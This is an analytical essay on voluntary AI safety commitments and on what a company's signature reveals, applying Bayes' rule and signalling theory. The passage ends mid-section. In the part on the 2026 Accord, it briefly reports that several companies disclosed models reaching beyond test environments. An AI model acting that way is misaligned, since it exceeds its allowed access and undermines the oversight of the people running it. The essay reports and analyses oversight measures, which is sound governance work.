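# What a company's signature on a voluntary AI safety commitment reveals

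## The shared safety documents that AI companies have signed

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that companies building artificial intelligence (AI) choose to make about testing, security and disclosure. Governments have organised the best-known ones. Since July 2023 the White House, the British and South Korean governments and the European Union have each presented the industry with a common text and published the names of the companies that agreed to it. Because most of what the companies do afterwards is not public, a signature is one of the few things outsiders can see early. They may infer from it that the company believes its products could be dangerous, or that it will keep to its precautions when they become expensive. How far those inferences hold depends first on what the company signed.

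A *shared framework* is a single safety document that several companies sign, and a *signatory* is a company on the public list of those that agreed to it. A *company safety policy*, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a document that one company writes, applies and can amend alone. A signatory that dislikes a line in a shared framework cannot delete it, and can only keep the promise, break it or leave. *Adherence* means doing what the signatory agreed to do, whether or not outsiders can see it. *Compliance evidence* is whatever outsiders can observe that bears on adherence, such as published policies, test reports and audits.

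### The White House voluntary commitments, 2023–2024

On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That day's White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises under three headings.

- Safety: the companies would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and share information about managing risks with one another, governments, civil society and academia.
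- Security: they would protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, and the thing a thief would want) and help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities.
- Trust: they would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

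The last of these promises describes something the companies hoped to sell anyway. The others ask for work, though mostly without a stated amount.

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, and describes the commitments as a "bridge to government action". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reports that Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024.

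The sixteen companies did not all join on the same terms. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company that trails the leaders could release models for years without the July wording covering any of them, whereas the September wording covers its next flagship. Wang and colleagues also object that companies in very different businesses received the same list of commitments, so some that largely do not develop models promised to guard model weights.

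The text also contained no principles for release decisions and no position on open-sourcing models, as noted in GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre. A company that tested a model, found a serious hazard and released the model anyway would have met the exact wording of the testing promise, even though that promise appears under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public".

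### The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted an AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and on the first day they announced that 16 organisations had agreed to a new set of safety commitments. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI) and seven organisations from elsewhere: Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's web page for the text notes further additions on 7 February 2025. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia brought the total to 20.

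At the same summit, governments signed other documents that companies are not party to, and the similar names cause confusion. According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to a Ministerial Statement on shared risk thresholds.

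The company text covers "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Signatories repeat most of the 2023 White House promises and add a procedure. Each company sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose those thresholds, and gives specific examples. It assesses its models against the thresholds before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds. It also sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and continues work only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If no safeguards can hold a model's risks below the thresholds, the signatories promise that they will neither build nor release it.

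That is a far stronger promise than anything in the 2023 text, because keeping it could mean giving up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, so two companies that sign the same sentence can take on very different obligations. The text limits this freedom somewhat, since companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

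The Seoul commitments also required each signatory to show how it met them by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The thresholds and procedures that give the promise its substance are therefore in a document the company controls. Under the Seoul text, these approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case the companies must publish an update with reasons. This means a signatory can loosen its policy considerably without any change to the Seoul text, and if it explains why, it can argue that it followed the agreed procedure.

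OpenAI published its progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), days before the French summit. The section on managing frontier risk opens with a policy that the company had published in December 2023, five months before it signed the Seoul commitments. The policy is good evidence that OpenAI complied with the duty to have one, but no evidence that signing caused OpenAI to write it.

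### The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2025

The European framework looks similar but is based on a binding law. The EU's AI Act places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, and it provides for a code of practice to spell out those duties. Independent experts drafted the Code under the European Commission's AI Office, and around a thousand participants from industry, academia and civil society commented on successive versions. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

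The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the third chapter, a signatory must write a safety framework, much as at Seoul, and may proceed with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. It must also give the framework to the AI Office, send the office a report on each model and notify it of serious incidents. About two dozen companies signed the Code in the first weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

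Signing the Code is voluntary, but complying with the Act is not. The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories gain a recognised way to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it by other means. Legal convenience is therefore reason enough to sign, even for a company that thinks the risks are exaggerated, and refusing to sign does not mean refusing the precautions. A company that signs the Code is mostly announcing how it means to satisfy a law that already binds it, whereas a company that signed the 2023 or Seoul text promised something that the law did not demand.

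### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six executives signed the newest of the four frameworks. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. "Super intelligence" in that title is the president's preferred name for AI, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. Several guests at the White House that day did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had signed all three earlier frameworks.

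The text fills one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company accepts:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
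2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company remedies the problems.

Recent incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment.

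The third and fourth layers go further than the 2023 and Seoul texts, which leave most of the checking to the company. But the auditor examines whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Business Standard observes that the Accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method; the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. None of the four layers contains a threshold or any counterpart to the Seoul undertaking to stop, so a company could pass every audit under the Accord with a model that it should not have built under its own Seoul thresholds.

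### Deadlines, checks and the price of a breach

| | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the text | Process under White House coordination | UK and South Korean governments announced it | Independent experts under the EU's AI Office | White House published it; Trump and six executives signed |
| Signatories | 16 | 16, later 20 | About two dozen at the start | 6 |
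| Deadline | None | Safety framework due by the French summit, February 2025 | The AI Act's own dates, August 2025 and August 2026 | None for the four layers; some dates followed in December 2026 |
| Who checks | No one | The company, which reports publicly | The AI Office | The company's external auditor and a board committee |
| Cost of a breach | Reputation; possibly a deception case | Reputation; possibly a deception case | Fines, if the company also breaches the Act | Reputation; possibly a deception case |
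| Leaving | No procedure; the promises run until regulation replaces them | No procedure; a company may revise its approach and give reasons | The Act still applies, and the company must show compliance another way | No procedure reported |

The 2023 commitments drew criticism from the start for what they left out. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* called for specific timelines, auditing, and monitoring. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that no one had created a mechanism to monitor implementation or inform the public about it. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump has since rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which built on the commitments. The commitments remain, but no one in government is responsible for asking companies about them.

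Voluntary commitments can still carry legal risk. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, a lawyer's commentary on the 2023 text, argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could treat a broken public promise as deception. The FTC looks at the overall message an ordinary consumer receives, so vague wording protects a company less than it would in a contract dispute. The agency has brought hundreds of cases over statements in privacy policies, and most ended in settlements. The argument is plausible and should apply to any promise a company makes to the American public, but the FTC may choose not to use this power. The Accord also creates a legal risk for companies that keep it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that regular meetings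 between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

### Four acts that "committed to" can mean

A headline saying that a company has committed to AI safety may refer to any of four acts. The company may have *endorsed a principle*. Huang did this at the White House when he said that "safety is how trust is earned", as *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports. No one could show that he had broken that principle. The company may have *signed a shared framework*, which attaches its name to particular words. It may have *published a policy*, which tells outsiders what the company means to do and lets them compare it with the company's conduct. Or it may have *acted*, for example by running a test, paying an auditor or keeping a model off the market.

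Companies sometimes adopt safety practices before a shared document asks for them. OpenAI published its policy before there was a Seoul text to sign, and Crowell & Moring note that many developers had internal safety teams before the Accord called for one. Wang and colleagues warn that a company can also claim to take part but implement none of the promises, implement only some of them, or implement them in ways that no one can verify. Only one of the eight White House commitments obliged companies to report publicly, so a company that reports nothing may still have done everything it promised.

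Zuckerberg's comment on the Accord, which The Western Journal reproduces, shows how quickly promising safeguards can be confused with putting them in place. He welcomed the promise by the heads of all the big American labs to have strong internal controls and several layers of review, and in the next sentence he said that people could therefore be more confident of the technology working as intended. To get from that promise to that confidence, each company still has to build the controls, hire an auditor, give the auditor access, and fix what the auditor finds.

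## How much a signature should change an observer's mind

Zuckerberg treated the companies' signed promise as a reason for greater confidence in their technology. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence, limits how much more confidence the signatures can justify. The *informativeness* of a signature is how much learning that a company signed, or did not, should change an observer's estimate of its beliefs or future conduct. If every kind of company was certain to sign, the signature is uninformative, even if the person signing was sincere.

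### Bayes' rule and the choice of hypothesis

The rule is easiest to use in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The observer starts with prior odds and multiplies them by a single number:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For a signature, the *likelihood ratio* is the probability that the company would sign if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability that it would sign if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 raises the observer's estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The observer calculates the ratio for a refusal in the same way, using the probabilities of refusing.

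A likelihood ratio compares competing hypotheses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, so the observer has to name a hypothesis before asking how much a signature supports it. "Takes safety seriously" can often mean any of three different hypotheses: that the company believes the risk from its models is serious, that it will publish a safety policy, or that it will hold back a profitable model if it turns out to be dangerous.

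A signature on the Seoul commitments is stronger evidence for some conclusions than for others. A company with no intention of publishing a safety framework had some reason not to sign, because anyone could see whether it had met the deadline. The likelihood ratio for "will publish a policy" is therefore probably well above 1. The ratio for "will hold back a profitable model" is much closer to 1, because the promise to stop work on a dangerous model may not be tested for years, and a company that would break it could sign almost as readily as one that would keep it. The signature also doesn't show whether a company's leaders are worried about the risk or signed because their competitors were signing.

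### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company is *committed* if it would keep its promise when doing so becomes expensive, and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a given company is committed. The company then receives one of two commitments to sign. The first is so easy to accept that nearly every company signs it. The second asks for enough that most uncommitted companies don't sign.

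| | Easy text | Demanding text |
|---|---|---|
| Committed companies that sign | 95% | 80% |
| Other companies that sign | 85% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a signature | 1.12 | 4 |
| Estimate after a signature | 53% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of a refusal | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Estimate after a refusal | 25% | 20% |
| Average information | 0.02 bits | 0.28 bits |

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, 100 are committed. If all 200 are offered the easy text, 95 committed companies and 85 others sign it. A randomly chosen signatory then has a 53% chance of being committed, barely above the initial 50%. Only 20 companies refuse, and 5 of those are committed, so a refusal lowers the estimate to 25%. The demanding text draws 100 signatures, 80 of them from committed companies, so signing it raises the estimate to 80%.

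The last row shows how much the observer learns on average, before knowing whether the company will sign. An observer at 50% starts with one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin toss. The remaining uncertainty at an estimate *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂ (1−*p*). For the easy text, this is 0.998 bits after a signature and 0.811 after a refusal. Since 90% of companies sign it, the average is about 0.98, so the observer gains 0.02 bits. For the demanding text, 0.72 bits remain after either answer, a gain of 0.28, about thirteen times as much.

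The "other companies" may differ from one another. Suppose that 80 of the 100 are opportunists, which sign whatever will look good and do so 95% of the time, as often as committed companies. The remaining 20 are objectors, which dislike the whole enterprise and sign only 45% of the time. Together they produce the 85 signatures in the example. A signature on the easy text then doesn't help an observer distinguish committed companies from opportunists. Committed companies rise from 50% of all companies to 53% of signatories only because objectors sign less often. Opportunists' share rises for the same reason, from 40% to 42%. A signature on this text should not reassure anyone who fears that companies will promise and then not deliver, because that fear is about opportunists.

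### Universal signing, refusal and repeated signatures

If every company signs, both probabilities are 100% and the ratio is 1, so an observer cannot use the list to rank the signers. The signatures do suggest that the terms required little of the least willing company, since companies with very different plans and opinions all accepted them. A commitment that every company signs may still do good if it changes what they do afterward.

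When nearly every company signs, a refusal can be far more informative than a signature. The observer's estimate, averaged over both outcomes, must equal the starting estimate, because otherwise the observer should have revised it before hearing any news. With the easy text, the estimate rises by just under 3 points for the 90% of companies that sign and falls by 25 points for the 10% that refuse. When few companies accept a text, a signature is more informative than a refusal. If 15% of committed companies and 5% of the others signed, a signature would raise the estimate to 75% and a refusal would lower it only to 47%.

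A missing name is a refusal only if the company had the chance to sign. Microsoft and Amazon did not necessarily refuse to sign the Accord, even though Nadella and Bezos attended the signing. If the White House offered the text only to the six companies that signed, an observer can learn something from the missing names about how the White House chose its partners, but nothing about Microsoft or Amazon. The same caution applies to the companies that did not appear beside Biden in July 2023.

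Several companies have signed three or all four of the shared frameworks. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that an observer can combine evidence by multiplying likelihood ratios or adding their logarithms. This works when the pieces of evidence are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. Signatures usually are not, because an opportunist that signed the first text will probably sign the next three as well. Treating four signatures on easy texts as independent would raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 61%, but with the mixture of companies described above, they raise it only to 55%. No number of further easy texts could raise it above 56%, because more signatures can rule out the objectors but not the opportunists.

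Companies can also sign part of a text, sign late, or sign while complaining, and each of these has its own likelihood ratio. The four latecomers to the Seoul list, for example, joined just before their frameworks were due. A company that joins so late may have already finished the work, or it may not take the deadline seriously. An observer can tell which by checking whether a framework appeared soon afterwards. A partial signature can reveal even more, because a company that rejects the parts it dislikes has shown that it does not sign everything put in front of it.

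### The EU Code: Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

In July 2025, large companies made different choices about the same European code of practice within two weeks of each other, and explained them publicly. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, as well as xAI, which signed only one chapter.

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, and the reasons it gave did not concern whether advanced models are dangerous. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, the company's chief global affairs officer, as saying that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also shared the fear of some European businesses that such over-reach would hold back the development of advanced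 models in Europe.

xAI announced its choice on 31 July. The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) quotes its statement, which begins "xAI supports AI safety" and goes on to call other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". The company singled out the copyright provisions as over-reach.

Companies that signed the Code raised these complaints too. Google signed the whole Code, yet in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could harm European competitiveness. Stieffatre's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* reports both companies' announcements, and their objections overlap a good deal. An observer who wants to know which companies think the Code is bad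 for innovation learns more from their statements than from the list of signatories.

The companies that signed in full also gave reasons that had little to do with danger. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* devotes most of its length to data centres, education, start-ups and economic growth, notes that EU countries are among the company's biggest markets, and discusses safety principles near the end. OpenAI also made its signature conditional on the EU's AI Board approving the text. Anthropic put transparency and safety first and said that the frameworks the Code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, an observer who had read that policy could have predicted the signature and would have learned little from it.

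Legal convenience gave every company another reason to sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and will presume good faith if they need time to implement all of it. Companies that don't sign must report their measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code line by line. They may also face more requests for information and access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that observers expected signatories to face smaller fines.

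Such incentives weaken the evidence that a signature provides. Suppose that, for the demanding text in the worked example, a legal benefit persuades half of the companies that would have refused to sign, in both the committed and uncommitted groups. Signing rates rise from 80% to 90% among committed companies and from 20% to 60% among the others. A signature then raises the estimated probability that a company is committed from 50% to only 60%, instead of 80%. A refusal still lowers it to 20%, because the benefit halves the refusal rate in both groups. Legal objections weaken the evidence from a refusal instead. If they lead half of the companies that would have signed in each group to refuse, a signature still raises the estimate to 80%, but a refusal lowers it only to 40%.

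Both forces were at work on the Code, so neither a signature nor a refusal should be taken at face value. The strength of the first is hard to judge because outsiders cannot yet check whether refusing the Code brings closer scrutiny on safety. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission did not name the companies that received the questions about safety and security. A second set of questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another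 way, which leaves companies that refuse with less freedom than the word "voluntary" suggests.

Meta's refusal to sign the Code is good evidence that it expected the drawbacks of signing to outweigh the legal convenience. It is weak evidence that Meta will neglect the precautions in the safety chapter, since the Act applies to Meta anyway. It is even weaker evidence of what Meta's leaders believe about severe risks, because a company could accept that the risks are serious and still object to the Code's text.

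Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, later announced that Meta would sign a different European code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. So Meta does not reject EU codes as such, which makes it easier to believe Kaplan's claim that he objected to the particular text of the earlier code. Signing the second code is weak evidence of anything else, since by Reinisch's account Meta had announced its approach to labelling such content in February 2024. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* also quotes the Commission's opinion that adherence to this second code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

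xAI's choice makes Meta's refusal somewhat more telling about safety than Kaplan's reasons would suggest. Companies could sign the safety chapter by itself, and xAI did. An objection to the copyright rules alone cannot explain why Meta left the safety chapter unsigned too. Kaplan's broader complaint about measures beyond the Act might explain it, if he had that chapter in mind, but the quoted statement does not name one. An observer should probably lower slightly the estimate that Meta welcomes EU supervision of its safety work, and leave the other estimates about where they were.

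By rejecting two chapters, xAI mainly revealed its views on copyright and disclosure. The rejection also makes its signature on the safety chapter more informative than a full signature from a company that signs everything, but only slightly, because xAI had to meet the Act's safety duties anyway and the safety chapter may have been the least burdensome.

### When no one knows the probabilities

No one has real figures to replace the 95% and the 85%, and no one can rerun July 2025 a hundred times to count how often Meta refuses. A critic could fairly say that these are guesses presented as measurements.

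Forensic experts increasingly give courts a likelihood ratio for a fingerprint or a fragment of glass, which the juror is supposed to combine with the rest of the case. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that the ratio is personal because it depends on which scenarios the expert considers and how much weight each one gets. Bayesian theory therefore gives a juror no reason to adopt the expert's number. The same objection applies to an analyst who announces "the" likelihood ratio of a signature. In the worked example, the 85% came from a guess that four in five uncommitted companies are opportunists. If only half of them are, the figure falls to 70%, a signature raises the estimate to 58% and a refusal lowers it to 14%. If they all are, whether a company signs the text is no evidence of its commitment.

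Lund and Iyer recommend that experts who use likelihood ratios report the range of values that reasonable models produce, with a separate range for each set of assumptions. Readers can then see how much of the answer comes from the data and how much from the modeller. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise notes that upper and lower bounds on a ratio can support useful conclusions even when its exact value is vague. For signatures, the natural starting point is the share of companies that signed, because it is the one quantity outsiders can sometimes observe.

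The table applies this to the two invented texts, again for an observer who starts at 50%.

| What the observer assumes | Easy text, 90% sign: after signature | Easy text: after refusal | Demanding text, 50% sign: after signature | Demanding text: after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share that signed | 44–56% | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| Also, committed companies are at least as likely to sign as others | 50–56% | 0–50% | 50–100% | 0–50% |
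| Also, the exact rates in the example | 53% | 25% | 80% | 20% |

The estimate in the first row can be bounded without knowing the two probabilities. Of 200 companies, 100 are committed and 180 sign the easy text. If all 20 refusers were uncommitted, 100 of the 180 signatories would be committed, or 56%. If all 20 refusers were committed, 80 of the signatories would be, or 44%. Any other mix of refusers gives an estimate between those two. In general, a signature cannot raise an estimate above the prior probability divided by the share of companies that sign. When nine in ten sign, a sceptic who starts at 20% cannot end above about 22%.

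So a nearly universal signature reveals little about its signers, even if the observer has no idea how likely each kind of company was to sign. A refusal can change the observer's estimate a lot, but without further assumptions the observer doesn't know in which direction. To count a refusal against a company, or a signature on a demanding text in its favor, the observer must assume that committed companies are at least as likely to sign as others. That is reasonable for most safety texts, but it could fail if the most careful companies refused a text because they found it too weak, or because their lawyers took its promises more literally than other companies' lawyers did.

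Of seven large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), six signed the EU Code's safety chapter, counting xAI. If the chance of signing in this group is about six in seven, the bound implies that a signature can move a 50% estimate of commitment no lower than 42% and no higher than 58%. Seven companies are too few to estimate the signing rate precisely, and an observer who chose a different group would get different limits. The full list of signatories would be a poor choice, though, because many of the companies on it have no models that the safety chapter covers, so signing added no obligations for them under that chapter.

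For Meta, the only refuser among the seven, the same calculation allows any probability from 0% to 100% that the company is committed. Assuming that committed companies are at least as likely to sign as uncommitted ones would cap the estimate at 50%. That assumption is safer for the safety chapter alone than for a package that includes copyright. How far the estimate should fall below 50% depends on how often a committed company would refuse on legal grounds, which can't be determined from the list of signatures.

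## Why costly promises say more than free ones

The demanding text in the worked example was informative only because most uncommitted companies refused to sign it. Their reason for refusing is not obvious, since signing takes a minute and is free. Economists developed signalling theory to study how people can prove things about themselves that others cannot see. Applied here, the theory starts from what each kind of company gains and loses by signing.

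### Costs that fall harder on the wrong type

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence imagined employers who can see how much schooling an applicant has had but not how productive the applicant is. In his simplest example, one group of workers produces goods worth 1 and another produces goods worth 2. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5.

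Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. That schooling costs less productive workers *y*, so they won't get it if *y* is more than 1. It costs more productive workers *y*/2, so they will get it as long as *y* is less than 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, employers can reliably identify the productive workers by their schooling, even though it taught them nothing useful.

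Schooling separates the two groups only because it costs them different amounts. If it cost both 0.75 a unit, either everyone would meet the requirement or no one would. A *costly signal* is therefore an action that a company without the claimed quality would find too expensive to copy. A lavish safety conference costs a lot but doesn't qualify, because a careless company can afford to host one too. Spence's productive workers also profit from schooling. With a requirement of 1.5, they pay 0.75 for a raise of 1, and they wouldn't get the schooling if they lost money on it.

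### What free statements can still convey

*Cheap talk* is a statement that is free to make and carries no direct penalty if false. It can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models an expert who advises a decision-maker but would prefer a somewhat different decision. The expert can't credibly report an exact figure, because the decision-maker expects some exaggeration. A rough report such as "low" or "high" can be credible, but it must become rougher as their interests diverge. In the paper's best-known example, the true figure is between 0 and 1, and the expert wants the decision-maker to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.05, the expert can credibly distinguish at most three ranges, and if it is 0.25 or more, nothing the expert says is informative.

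Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives a more familiar case. A job applicant who knows her own ability tells an employer whether she would suit a demanding job. The employer can believe her if she would be miserable in a job beyond her ability, but learns nothing from her claim if she would want the demanding job whatever her ability.

An AI company's free statements are more believable on some subjects than on others. A company that says which format it prefers for incident reports has little reason to lie, so a government can believe it. But a company that would release a dangerous model wants the public to think it wouldn't, and so does a cautious company. Both can make the same free statement, so it doesn't show which kind of company is making it.

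Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She uses "beneficence signaling" to mean all the ways AI developers can convey that their technology and methods are good for society. She argues that statements of ethical commitment cannot do this by themselves, because a message's meaning depends on how reliably it accompanies the behaviour it describes. She starts with a game in which one player sees how a coin landed and sends one of two arbitrary messages to another player, who has to guess the result. If both players gain from a correct guess, they eventually settle on a code, even if they began without a common language. If the sender instead gained whenever the other player guessed "heads", the messages would soon stop depending on how the coin landed.

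### A model of signing, keeping and ignoring

A company loses nothing by signing a commitment but may lose a lot by breaking it. Its signature can therefore be either cheap talk or a costly signal, depending on what happens to companies that break their word. A small model with invented figures shows where the line between the two falls.

Suppose signing brings a company a benefit *B* of $50 million in goodwill, contracts and easier hiring. Keeping the promise costs a committed company $30 million and a less committed one $80 million, perhaps because the second would have to drop products that the first never wanted to launch. A company that signs and then ignores the promise loses *q* × *F* on average, where *q* is the chance that outsiders expose it and *F* is what it loses if they do.

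A committed company, by definition, keeps what it signs. It signs because doing so gains it 50 − 30 = $20 million. The other company would lose $30 million if it signed and kept the promise, so it either refuses or signs and cheats. With a 10% chance of exposure and a loss of $100 million if exposed, cheating costs it $10 million on average and leaves it $40 million better off. Both companies therefore sign, and a signature has a likelihood ratio of 1, which makes it uninformative. If the chance of exposure rises to 60%, cheating costs $60 million on average, which is more than signing is worth. Only the committed company then signs, so a signature is conclusive evidence of commitment.

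In general, call the cost of keeping the promise *k* for the committed company and *K* for the other. A signature tells the two apart when

*k* < *B* < the smaller of *K* and *qF*

For a signature to reveal commitment, signing must be worth more to a committed company than keeping the promise costs it, and worth less to an uncommitted company than either keeping the promise or cheating would cost. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens when these conditions hold and when they fail.

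| Benefit of signing | Expected cost of cheating | Committed company | Other company | What a signature reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | Signs and keeps | Signs and cheats | Nothing |
| 50 | 60 | Signs and keeps | Refuses | The signer is committed |
| 100 | 90 | Signs and keeps | Signs and keeps | Nothing, but both companies adhere |
| 20 | 10 | Refuses | Signs and cheats | The signer is not committed |

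In the last row, where signing brings little and no one checks, only a company that doesn't intend to keep the commitment signs it. An observer who counts every signature in a company's favour would then be wrong every time.

Low costs also don't show that a company is committed. Suppose the company with the $30 million cost cheats whenever that is cheaper. At a 10% chance of exposure it would cheat too, because cheating has an expected cost of $10 million and keeping the promise costs $30 million. It would keep the promise once the chance of exposure passed 30%. Between 30% and 50%, both companies still sign, but only this one keeps the promise.

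The quantities in the model are fixed, but in practice they change. Part of the benefit of signing comes from what outsiders infer, so the benefit should shrink if they realise that everyone signs. It may not disappear, because a company whose rivals have all signed has to worry about how refusing would look.

A company may also have to give up more to keep its promise than it expected when it signed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If a pledge is backed by reputation, even an aggressive government must stand to lose more than it would gain by breaking it. Otherwise such a government could pretend to be restrained, wait until it had the technology, and then break its word. They add that a government's aims can change with its personnel, so an honest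 signal today may be weak evidence of its later choices.

Both problems also apply to companies. A calculating company may sign in good faith when keeping the promise would cost $30 million, then find three years later that it would cost $300 million. An expected penalty of $60 million would no longer deter it from breaking the promise, and the people who signed may have left.

### Fearon's two mechanisms and Quek's four

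Political scientists study a similar problem with threats of war, which a government can make whether or not it means to fight. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests: Tying Hands Versus Sinking Costs* (1997) describes two ways to make such a threat believable. A government can *sink costs* by spending money it can't recover, which makes sense only if it cares a great deal about the dispute. Or it can *tie its hands* by arranging to suffer if it backs down, for instance by making the threat so publicly that a retreat would be humiliating. A government that ties its hands suffers this penalty only if it is challenged and then backs down.

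Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two differ in two respects at once. A government that sinks costs pays now, whatever it does later. A government that ties its hands pays later, and only if it breaks its word. Mixing the two respects gives two more mechanisms:

- *Installment costs* come later and are due whatever the sender does. Building a military base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost, but running it year after year is an installment cost.
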